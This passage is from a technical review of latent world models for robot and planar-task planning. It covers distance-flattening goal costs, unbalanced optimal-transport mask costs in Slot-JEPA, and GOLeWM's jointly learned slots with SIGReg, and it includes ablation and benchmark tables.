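|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units, the cost hardly changes and then falls slightly, so moving away from the goal can look like progress. Singh replaced only the cost, using a small network trained to estimate how many steps separate two recorded frames, and success on the 100-step goals rose to 98%. The improvement depends on the predictor, however. With the original LeWM weights, whose predictions drift further from real encodings, the learned cost raised success only from 14% to 34%, while the distance between positions decoded by a linear regression reached 70%. These results come from one simple environment, with one training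 run per model.

You, Tao and colleagues separated the two sources of failure more cleanly in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026). Their cost links the encoding of each training image to its nearest neighbours and measures the shortest path to the goal through these links. They ran the planner twice with each cost, once with LeWM's predictor and once with the simulator, which makes no prediction errors. The table gives success rates on 100 pairs of start and goal.

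| Task and steps to goal | Squared distance, learned predictor | Squared distance, simulator | Path cost, learned predictor | Path cost, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| PushT, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| PushT, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

On TwoRoom, perfect prediction did not improve results with the squared distance. On PushT with goals 50 steps away, perfect prediction alone added 15 points, the path cost alone added 18, and the two together added 41.

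The flattening also occurs in models other than LeWM. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports it for DINO-WM. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, found it with patch features from another frozen network. They trained a small adapter on the order in which images appeared in the planner's successful attempts, and used it only in the goal cost. With the adapter, success rose from 54% to 98% in a two-room task and from 82% to 96% in a maze.

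Even a cost that measures distance correctly can mislead a planner. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) planned robot-arm tasks with the real simulator, using the true distances from the hand and objects to their targets as the cost. With five-step rollouts, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from 5 to 20 steps ahead. A gripper may have to move around an object before grasping it, and a short rollout that ends during the detour scores worse than one that goes straight towards the target.

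### Comparing masks by transport

Suppose a block covers 2 cells in a row of 40, and its mask is 1 on those cells and 0 elsewhere. The goal mask has the same shape but lies further along the row. A pointwise distance adds up the cell-by-cell differences between the two masks. A transport cost measures how far the mask's mass would have to move to match the goal, here using the squared distance for each cell.

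| Shift between the masks | Pointwise distance | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cells | 0 | 0 |
| 1 cell | 2 | 2 |
| 2 cells | 4 | 8 |
| 20 cells | 4 | 800 |

Once the masks stop overlapping, the pointwise distance stays at 4. A plan that brings the block from 20 cells away to 2 therefore doesn't reduce the pointwise distance, but it reduces the transport cost by 99%. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses a similar example, with two parallel lines, to argue for a transport distance in training image generators.

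Ordinary transport requires both masks to have the same total mass. Real masks grow and shrink as objects approach the camera or pass behind something. Séjourné, Peyré and Vialard (2022), in *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics*, review a version that allows mass to appear or disappear for a price. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, made this unbalanced transport the goal cost of an object-centric planner. For a predicted mask $p$ and a goal mask $q$, it is

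$$\mathcal{T}(p,q) = \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,c_{ij} \;+\; \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\mathbf{1}\,\|\,p) \;+\; \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\top}\mathbf{1}\,\|\,q).$$

The transport plan $\pi$ moves mass $\pi_{ij}$ from patch $i$ to patch $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the squared distance between the patches, with the image's width and height scaled to 1. The vector $\pi\mathbf{1}$ lists how much mass leaves each patch, and $\pi^{\top}\mathbf{1}$ lists how much arrives. The two KL terms penalise any difference between these amounts and the masks, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. An iterative algorithm finds a plan that nearly minimises the total, with a small extra term added to smooth the plan.

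Allowing mass to disappear brings back some of the flattening. For one unit of mass that has to move a distance $d$, the exact minimum without smoothing is

$$\mathcal{T} = 2\rho\,\big(1 - e^{-d^2/(2\rho)}\big).$$

Wen and colleagues used $\rho = 0.2$ on their planar tasks, which gives a cost of 0.19 for a distance of half the image's width and 0.37 for the full width, compared with 0.25 and 1 under ordinary transport. The cost still rises across the whole image, but more slowly. Their algorithm stops after five rounds, so its actual values will differ. If the penalty were proportional to the missing mass, the cost would be flat beyond a certain distance because, as *Linear Optimal Partial Transport Embedding* (2023) explains, destroying mass and creating it elsewhere would then have a lower cost than moving it.

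### Fixed slots and moving masks

Slot-JEPA keeps each slot's vector fixed as its object moves and changes only the slot's mask, whereas in most of the slot models so far the vector changes. Its encoder is V-JEPA 2.1, a network pretrained on images and video, and a slot module summarises a few reference images as 16 slots. For any image of the same environment, a decoder divides each patch among the slots, with shares that add up to one. The sum of the slots, weighted by these shares, approximates the patch's features. Wen and colleagues trained the slot module on videos of human activities and did not train it further for the control tasks.

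The slots therefore describe what is in the scene, and the masks describe where. Slots without position, like those of Sabri and colleagues, may be a poor state for planning, but Slot-JEPA's predictor outputs masks and its goal cost compares them.

Using the same reference slots for the current image, the predictions and the goal image also keeps the slots in the same order. If slot 3 represents the block in one, it represents the block in all of them. Slot-JEPA therefore needs no Hungarian matching, unlike the planner in *Causal-JEPA*. However, Wen and colleagues note that a slot may cover several things, and two identical blocks would probably share one. In that case, the cost would not depend on which block ends up where.

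Masks are less compact than slot vectors. A 384 by 384 image has 576 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so its 16 masks contain 9,216 numbers, while the state in Slot-MPC contains 512.

The predictor also has a memory of observed transitions, each consisting of the masks before and after an action, the action itself and, where available, a few measurements such as the gripper's position. Before each prediction it retrieves five transitions, usually ones with mask sizes, mask positions and measurements similar to the current ones, but sometimes others for variety. One part of the network then predicts each slot's mask separately, and another models how the slots affect one another.

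CEM chooses actions by minimising the transport cost plus a pointwise distance between the masks. Both terms give more weight to slots whose masks must change to match the goal. This weighting addresses the weakness of the mask-based cost that Spieler and colleagues tried in Slot-MPC.

### Planar tasks, new layouts and new shapes

Wen and colleagues ran 50 cases on each of six tasks. In TwoRoom, Maze and PushT, the layouts and shapes were the same in training and testing. In TwoRoomR and MazeR, the walls were in new places in testing. In PushObj, the model trained on four block shapes (I, Z, small T and square) and was tested on pushing an L and a plus sign.

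| Method | TwoRoom | Maze | PushT | TwoRoomR | MazeR | PushObj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 50% | 100% | 74% | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, patches | 50% | 94% | 58% | 50% | 86% | 46% |
| LeWM | 80% | 98% | 88% | 52% | 88% | 30% |
| Slot-JEPA | 100% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 96% | 58% |

Slot-JEPA is first or tied for first on every task, but some leads are small. Its 4-point lead over LeWM on PushT comes from two cases, and each score comes from a single training run. Its 58% on PushObj is 29 cases out of 50, consistent with a true rate between about 44% and 71%. The patch version of V-JEPA 2.1 rises from 46% to 54% when the planner also receives the goal state as numbers. PushObj is still closer to a fair test of new shapes than the test by Nazirjonov and colleagues, whose models all failed after training on a single shape.

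Two features of the set-up favour Slot-JEPA. Before each case with a new layout or shape, it carries out random actions there and stores the results in its memory, which gives it some experience of the scene. In the four navigation tasks, its transport cost also adds a penalty for paths through a wall. The model finds the walls itself by looking for slots whose masks don't move, but this step suits mazes and provides little evidence about pushing. PushT, PushObj and the robot-arm tasks use the plain transport cost.

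### Robot-arm tasks

For the second test, Wen and colleagues trained the predictor on DROID's recordings of real robots, then planned for a simulated robot arm. The 108 cases cover reaching an object, picking one up, rotating it and placing it in a container. The planner sees images from three cameras. All tasks except reaching have two goal images, for example one of the grasp and one of the finished placement, so the goals guide the arm through the necessary detour.

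| Method | Reach | Pick | Rotate | Place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, patches | 13 of 18 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 38 of 108 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, patches, with the memory predictor | 16 of 18 | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 63 of 108 |
| Slot-JEPA | 18 of 18 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 93 of 108 |

On Rotate and Place, the patch versions started their search from actions pointing towards the target's true position while the gripper was more than 30 centimetres from it. Slot-JEPA had only the goal images, yet its lead is largest on these two tasks. Wen and colleagues built this set of cases themselves from an existing simulator, and no other group has yet reported results on it.

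### Correlating the cost with real distance

Wen and colleagues tested whether the goal cost tracked progress by comparing it with the distance between the gripper's real state (its pose and opening) and its goal state. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when ranking the steps by either quantity gives the same order and about 0 when the quantities are unrelated. For each step, they calculated a predicted cost, which the planner assigned to its chosen action before carrying it out, and an observed cost, which comes from the camera image taken afterwards.

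A weak correlation between the predicted cost and the real distance could come from either the predictor or the cost. The observed cost involves no prediction, so if it doesn't follow the real distance, the problem is in the cost and a better predictor would not fix it. If the observed cost follows the distance well and the predicted cost doesn't, the problem is in the predictor. The table gives averages over the three cameras.

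| Method | Observed cost and distance | Predicted cost and distance | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, patches | 0.43 | 0.42 | 38 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, patches, with the memory predictor | 0.30 | 0.37 | 63 |
| Slot-JEPA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 93 |

The patch versions already have a low correlation with the observed cost, which suggests that the cost is the problem. Slot-JEPA's correlation is only 0.07 lower with the predicted cost than with the observed cost, so its predictor does little to weaken the correlation along the paths it takes. By contrast, Jia and colleagues found that the predictions were at fault for DINO-WM on Metaworld, so which part fails depends on the model and the task.

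The methods in the first two rows use the same patch features and cost, so their observed correlations should be equal. They differ because Wen and colleagues measured each method on its own trajectories. Part of Slot-JEPA's 0.83 may therefore come from its more successful movements, in which cost and distance both fall steadily. Calculating every cost on the same set of images, as Singh did, would remove this problem. Of the two patch versions, the one with the memory predictor solved 25 more cases despite its lower correlations. The distance is measured only for the gripper, so it would not reflect a dropped object. The correlations cover only the actions that the planner chose, not the ones it rejected.

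### How much came from the cost and how much from the memory

Each ablation on the planar tasks and on reaching changes one part of the system. The first column of results is the average over TwoRoom, Maze, TwoRoomR and MazeR.

| Version | Navigation | PushT | PushObj | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Slot-JEPA | 96.5% | 92% | 58% | 100% |
| Pointwise mask cost only, no transport | 89% | 82% | 50% | 89% |
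| Memory predictor, but only recent transitions | 86% | 76% | 58% | 56% |
| Memory predictor, random transitions | 74% | 80% | 48% | 94% |
| Ordinary sequential predictor, recent transitions | 98% | 76% | 40% | not tested |

The transport term adds 24 successes in the 300 planar cases and 2 in the 18 reaching cases. The gain on any single task is small enough to be chance, but all seven tasks improve. Replacing the memory predictor with an ordinary one does not lower success in navigation, but lowers it by 16 points on PushT and 18 on PushObj, about twice the drop from removing the transport term on those tasks.

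Neither part accounts for most of the lead over patches on the easier tasks. Without transport, Slot-JEPA still succeeds in 96% of TwoRoom cases and 82% of PushT cases, compared with 50% and 58% for the V-JEPA 2.1 patches. Comparing masks cell by cell, with extra weight on the slots that have to change, apparently works much better than comparing patch features.

On the robot arm, adding the memory predictor to the patch model solves 25 more cases, and switching from patches to slots with the transport cost solves another 30. The second step changes both the state and the cost. Wen and colleagues tested the pointwise mask cost only on reaching, where it solved 16 of 18 cases, so it is unclear how much of the large gain on Rotate and Place comes from the transport cost.

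## Learning objects and dynamics together: GOLeWM

Slot-JEPA, Slot-MPC and the model in *Causal-JEPA* all train one network to find objects and then a second network to predict how they move. The first network gets no signal about which details matter for acting, so it may encode the texture of a table as carefully as the angle of a block, and the second network has to work from that encoding. Nazirjonov and colleagues, whose encoder also came from a separate first stage, call for training the encoder and the world model together.

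STICA and LPWM already learn objects and dynamics together, but both rely on reconstruction. An older model, C-SWM, did so without reconstruction. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes C-SWM as representing a scene as a set of object vectors, linking them with a graph network, and learning by contrasting true next states with false ones. Its developers tested how well it predicted but did not test whether an agent could plan with it.

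GOLeWM (Donninelli and Panizon, December 2026) learns slots and their dynamics together from pixels and actions, then plans with the slots. It uses no reconstruction, pretrained network or object labels. It extends LeWM, and its name stands for Global and Object-centric LeWorldModel.

### Collapse, and how SIGReg prevents it

Reconstruction has one great advantage: a decoder can't redraw different images from the same vector, so the encoder has to tell the images apart. A prediction loss alone makes no such demand. Suppose the state has two numbers and training arrives at

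$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{enc}(o) &= (0,0) \quad \text{for every image } o,\\ \mathrm{pred}\big((0,0),a\big) &= (0,0) \quad \text{for every action } a.\end{aligned}$$

Every prediction is exactly right, so the loss is zero. But the goal image also becomes $(0,0)$, so every plan has a goal cost of 0 and the planner can't choose between them.

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call this complete collapse and distinguish it from dimensional collapse, in which the vectors still differ but fill only part of the space. For example, if the second number is always twice the first, it adds no information. They designed SIGReg, the regulariser that LeWM and GOLeWM use, to prevent both kinds of collapse by pushing the vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which spreads equally in all directions.

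Testing a distribution in 192 dimensions directly is impractical, so SIGReg tests it along random lines. For a random direction $u$, it turns each of the $N$ vectors in a batch into one number, $h_n = u\cdot z_n$, and computes the Epps–Pulley statistic:

$$T = N\int \Big|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\,i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2 e^{-t^2/2}\,dt.$$

The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the batch, which encodes the whole distribution of the $h_n$, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. SIGReg is the average of $T$ over many directions. The method is justified by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, which says that if the projections match a Gaussian along every direction, the full distribution matches too.

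For the collapsed encoder above, every $h_n$ is 0 and the batch average is 1 for all $t$. The integral is 0.41, so a batch of 128 images has $T \approx 52$. A batch drawn from a standard Gaussian has an average $T$ of about 1.1. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that collapse to any other single vector is also penalized.

SIGReg is weaker against dimensional collapse. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, confined batches of 256 vectors to a subspace and adjusted them to lower their SIGReg value. When the vectors had 64 dimensions but used only 32, the test accepted 90% of the batches as Gaussian. Larger batches made the collapse easier to detect, but testing more directions did not. The test also gets weaker as the dimension grows, and GOLeWM's setting of 192 dimensions and 128 images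 per batch is harder than theirs.

A strict Gaussian may not be desirable. Five numbers describe the state of a PushT scene, two for the pusher's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. In Two-Room, only the agent's two coordinates change. Maes and colleagues suspect that LeWM plans poorly there because so few quantities vary while the loss pushes the whole vector toward a Gaussian. PLDM, a similar model that prevents collapse with a more complicated loss, plans better in Two-Room, although LeWM's vector gives the agent's position just as accurately.

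Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026) therefore relaxed the constraint in *Sub-JEPA* by projecting LeWM's vector into many small random subspaces and applying SIGReg in each. This raised success on Two-Room from 84.3% to 95.0%. The gains were largest on the tasks where the vectors came to use fewer directions.

### One encoder, two predictors

GOLeWM does not impose this constraint on the slots and applies SIGReg only to a summary of them. Its encoder is a small convolutional network followed by Slot Attention, which produces two or four slots of 128 numbers each. The slots start from the same learned vectors for every image, and the encoder processes each image on its own, so the model can encode observations in exactly the same way as goal images, which have no preceding video.

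Two branches share the encoder.

The global branch uses a transformer to combine the slots into one 192-dimensional scene vector, and a predictor computes the next scene vector from up to three past ones and their actions. The branch uses LeWM's loss, which is the squared prediction error plus 0.09 times SIGReg. Both terms train the encoder through the slots.

The slot branch predicts the next set of slots. In each layer of its transformer, the slots and the action first attend to one another within a time step, and then each attends to its own past. The output is a change to add to the current slots, and before training this change is zero, so the predictor starts from the assumption that nothing moves. The slot loss is

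$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{slot}} = \frac{\text{mean squared error of the predicted slots}}{\text{variance of the slots in the batch}}.$$

Nothing fixes the scale of the slots, so without the division, halving it would cut the error to a quarter even if the predictions were no better. Donninelli and Panizon treat the target slots as fixed, so this loss's gradient reaches the encoder only through the input slots, and it is scaled down to a tenth.

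The planner compares slots by index, without Hungarian matching, so each slot must keep the same role from image to image. GOLeWM encourages this with a contrastive loss. The model averages the image features under each slot's mask. The loss pulls this average towards the same slot's averages in other frames and recordings, and pushes it away from the averages of other slots.

SlotContrast treats slots from other videos as negative examples, even when they have the same slot number. This makes sense for varied videos, but every PushT recording has the same pusher and block, so GOLeWM can use the other recordings as positive examples.

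GOLeWM also contrasts image features, whereas SlotContrast contrasts the slot vectors themselves. Donninelli and Panizon chose this to limit the shortcut that the learned starting vectors offer. It may also help that the features come from an early layer, before the network adds position information, so the loss puts little pressure on a slot to stay the same when its object moves.

The total loss adds the parts together:

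$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + w\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{slot}} + 0.002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}\big),$$

where $w$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first tenth of training.

### Success on four tasks

Donninelli and Panizon tested GOLeWM on the four tasks of the LeWM benchmark, with three training runs per task and 300 episodes per run. CEM searched with LeWM's usual settings, and each goal image came from the same recording as the start, 25 steps later. In the table, OC-RGB is a version of GOLeWM that learns its slots by reconstruction.

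| Method | Two-Room | Reacher | PushT | OGBench-Cube | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 97.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| LeWM | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 67.3% | 79.8% |
| DINO-WM, no proprioception | 100.0% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Sub-JEPA | 95.0% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 76.3% | 86.1% |
| OC-RGB | 99.8% | 84.7% | 81.0% | 63.9% | 82.3% |
| GOLeWM, planning with the scene vector | 89.8% | 83.0% | 88.1% | 71.3% | 83.1% |
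| GOLeWM, planning with slots | 99.8% | 83.6% | 96.1% | 92.0% | 92.9% |

GOLeWM has the best mean by almost 7 points. Its advantage comes from PushT and OGBench-Cube. All the methods are within 7 points of one another on Reacher, and GOLeWM only matches DINO-WM on Two-Room.

Donninelli and Panizon copied the first four rows from the Sub-JEPA paper. For that paper, Zhao and colleagues ran LeWM and Sub-JEPA themselves but copied the PLDM and DINO-WM scores from the LeWM paper. The choice of source matters most on PushT, where Maes and colleagues report 96.0% for LeWM but Zhao and colleagues measured 84.7%. Other groups have measured 88% and 94%. GOLeWM's 96.1% is essentially the same as the highest of these figures. The table also leaves out the version of DINO-WM that receives proprioception, which succeeds in 92.0% of PushT episodes, though GOLeWM doesn't receive that input.

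The result on OGBench-Cube is stronger. GOLeWM's three training runs succeeded in 91.3% to 93.0% of episodes, compared with a mean of 67.3% for LeWM and 48% for a random policy. GOLeWM also beats DINO-WM by 6 percentage points with an encoder trained from scratch, although the DINO-WM score has no measure of spread.

Under the same planner settings, GOLeWM is 11 points ahead on PushT and 19 points ahead on OGBench-Cube of the SlotContrast model of Nazirjonov and colleagues, which learns its slots in a separate first stage, even though that model uses pretrained features. The two groups trained and tested separately, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap on the cube task is large.

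### Planning with slots or with the scene vector

Because GOLeWM has both a scene vector and slots, the same trained model can plan with either. Planning with slots instead of the scene vector raised the mean from 83.1% to 92.9%. The gain was 21 points on OGBench-Cube, 10 on Two-Room, 8 on PushT and less than 1 on Reacher. This is one of the cleanest comparisons of the two kinds of state because the encoder, the training data and the search are identical.

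Comparing the two branches doesn't completely isolate the effect of the state, because the scene predictor has three layers and the slot predictor has four, and the goal costs measure distance in different spaces. Donninelli and Panizon report no rollout errors for either branch, so their results don't show whether the slot predictor is more accurate.

Their analysis of the vectors suggests why the slot cost might work better. On PushT, they measured each representation's effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which its variance is spread. The scene vector had an effective rank of about 82 out of 192. A standard Gaussian would have 192, so SIGReg did not reach its target, although the total variance (191.8) almost exactly matched a Gaussian's. The four slots joined together had an effective rank of only about 10 out of 512.

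The variance in the slots was also in useful places:

| Slot in one PushT model | Mostly covers | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Background | 0.01 |
| 1 | Pusher | 58.86 |
| 2 | Part of the block | 6.81 |
| 3 | Block | 100.84 |

The goal cost sums squared distances over the slots, so a slot that hardly varies has little effect on it. In this model, the slots for the pusher and the block account for 96% of the variance, and the background for less than 0.01%. The planner's cost therefore depends almost entirely on the two objects that matter for the task. Slot-JEPA had to add weights to its cost to get a similar effect.

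The transformer also loses some information when it combines the slots. Donninelli and Panizon fitted linear regressions from each representation to the true state. The predicted block angle had a correlation of 0.939 with the true angle when read from the joined slots, and 0.850 when read from the scene vector. But models with more accurate readouts do not always score higher on PushT. DINO-WM's features gave the highest angle correlation, 0.979, yet DINO-WM without proprioception has the lowest PushT score in the table.

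A further test could separate the effect of the slot predictor from that of the goal cost. The transformer that builds the scene vector takes slots as input, so a planner could roll out the slots, combine the predicted final slots into a scene vector and compare that with the goal. If success on OGBench-Cube stayed near 92%, the advantage would come from the slot predictor, and if success fell towards 71%, from the goal cost.

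### Reconstruction against prediction

OC-RGB keeps GOLeWM's encoder, slot predictor, contrastive loss and planner, but drops the global branch and SIGReg. Instead, it trains the encoder to reconstruct the image through a slot-by-slot decoder like SAVi's. OC-RGB matched GOLeWM on Two-Room and scored 1 point higher on Reacher, but it succeeded in fewer episodes on PushT (81.0% against GOLeWM's 96.1%) and OGBench-Cube (63.9% against 92.0%).

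The pattern fits the weakness of pixel losses for small objects. In Two-Room and Reacher, only the agent or the arm moves. In the other two tasks, the agent has to move an object, which in OGBench-Cube is a small cube next to a large arm.

Success was also lower with reconstruction in two other experiments on PushT. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWM, success fell from 96.0% to 86.0%, though with a spread of 7.5 points between runs. When Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM's predictor with its decoder's error, success fell by 12 points. Both experiments added reconstruction to the prediction loss, whereas OC-RGB replaces the global prediction loss with reconstruction.

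OC-RGB also differs from GOLeWM in that its encoder learns nothing from the dynamics, as in a two-stage system. Donninelli and Panizon blocked the slot loss from influencing the encoder because training became unstable otherwise. The 15-point and 28-point gaps therefore measure the combined effect of reconstructing pixels and not learning from prediction. They also apply only to pixel reconstruction. SlotContrast, which reconstructs the features of a pretrained network, scores between OC-RGB and GOLeWM on both tasks.

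### What each part of the loss contributes

On PushT, Donninelli and Panizon tested versions of GOLeWM with parts removed, using one training run per version and 300 test episodes. They ran most versions twice, once with a tenth of the slot loss's gradient reaching the encoder and once with none.

| Version | A tenth of the slot gradient reaches the encoder | None reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Full GOLeWM | 98.3% | 97.7% |
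| No global prediction | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| No SIGReg | 1.3% | 16.0% |
| No contrastive loss | 97.0% | not tested |

The three full PushT models ranged from 93.3% to 98.3%, so differences of one or two points are not meaningful. Larger differences can't be explained by variation between training runs alone.

Without SIGReg, success falls to 1.3%, no better than a random policy's 2%, or to 16.0% if the slot gradient is also blocked. The 1.3% is consistent with a collapsed encoder and the 16.0% with at most a partial collapse, but Donninelli and Panizon don't report whether the vectors collapsed. The contrastive loss, which was still active, was not enough to keep the slots useful for planning.

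In the row without global prediction, blocking the slot gradient leaves the encoder to learn only from SIGReg and the contrastive loss, neither of which involves actions, and success is 25.7%. Letting through a tenth of the slot gradient raises success to 56.0%. With global prediction, success is about 98% whether or not the slot gradient gets through. An encoder that learns from the consequences of actions thus supports much better planning than one that doesn't, and on this task predicting the whole scene helps it more than predicting the separate slots. This is odd for an object-centric model, since the global branch has no objects.

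### Worse masks, equally good plans

Without the contrastive loss, the masks overlapped more and separated the objects less clearly from the background, but the model still succeeded in 97.0% of episodes. Blocking the slot gradient in the full model also made the masks less distinct, and the model succeeded in 97.7% of episodes. If cleaner masks caused better plans, at least one of these changes should have lowered the success rate.

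This seems to contradict the sweep by Nazirjonov and colleagues, in which PushT success rose with mask quality. The two results are compatible if both of GOLeWM's weaker versions still have masks good enough to be in the range where success levelled off in that sweep. Donninelli and Panizon compare masks by eye on a sample image and report no FG-ARI or mBO, so nobody can check whether this is so.

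More likely, mask quality in the sweep was a proxy for something else that improves during training, such as how precisely the slots record positions. GOLeWM's slots learn about positions from the prediction losses, which don't require the slots to divide the scene cleanly. In one PushT model, the slot that covered the pusher also encoded the block's position, with a correlation of 0.873. The planner sums the distances over all four slots, so any of them can hold the block's position.

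The attention maps of different training runs support this. In all three PushT runs a slot highlighted the pusher, but the mask on the block covered anywhere from a small patch to most of it. On OGBench-Cube every run had a slot on the cube. The runs differed in how they divided the gripper, arm and background among slots, but success stayed within two points. Donninelli and Panizon acknowledge that three runs are too few to test for a correlation.

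The experiment also shows that the planner didn't need the contrastive loss to keep each slot on the same object, since frequent swaps would have ruined the goal cost. The learned starting vectors probably keep the slots consistent, because the set of objects never changes.

Clean masks are therefore not necessary with two moving objects. They could still matter in scenes with more objects or new combinations of them, where object-centric models should in theory help most. A slot that mixes the pusher with the block is harmless when both are always present, but once a second block appears, it is unclear what the slot represents.

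### Where the results stop

Donninelli and Panizon did not test GOLeWM on such scenes. They set the number of slots by hand, two for Two-Room and Reacher and four for PushT and OGBench-Cube, and each task has the same objects in every episode. The contrastive loss depends on this, because it assumes that slot 3, for example, holds the same object in every recording. If the objects differed between recordings, the loss would pull the representations of unrelated objects together. The tasks also don't test whether a slot can keep track of an object while it is hidden. GOLeWM encodes each image separately, so the current slots contain no information about a hidden object, and only the predictor's short history could preserve it. Donninelli and Panizon propose explicit matching between predicted and goal slots, and a prediction loss that accounts for hidden objects.

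Each test episode takes its start and goal from points 25 steps apart in the training recordings. The planner also looks 25 steps ahead, so every goal is within its planning horizon. GOLeWM's goal cost is a squared distance, like LeWM's, which Singh found flattens out for distant goals. Donninelli and Panizon did not test GOLeWM on such goals.

Like LeWM, GOLeWM learns its encoder from recordings of a single task, and it may also share LeWM's fragility when a scene's colours or background change. Donninelli and Panizon suggest pretrained features for visually richer scenes, but if the pretrained network were frozen, that part of the encoder would again not learn what matters for acting.
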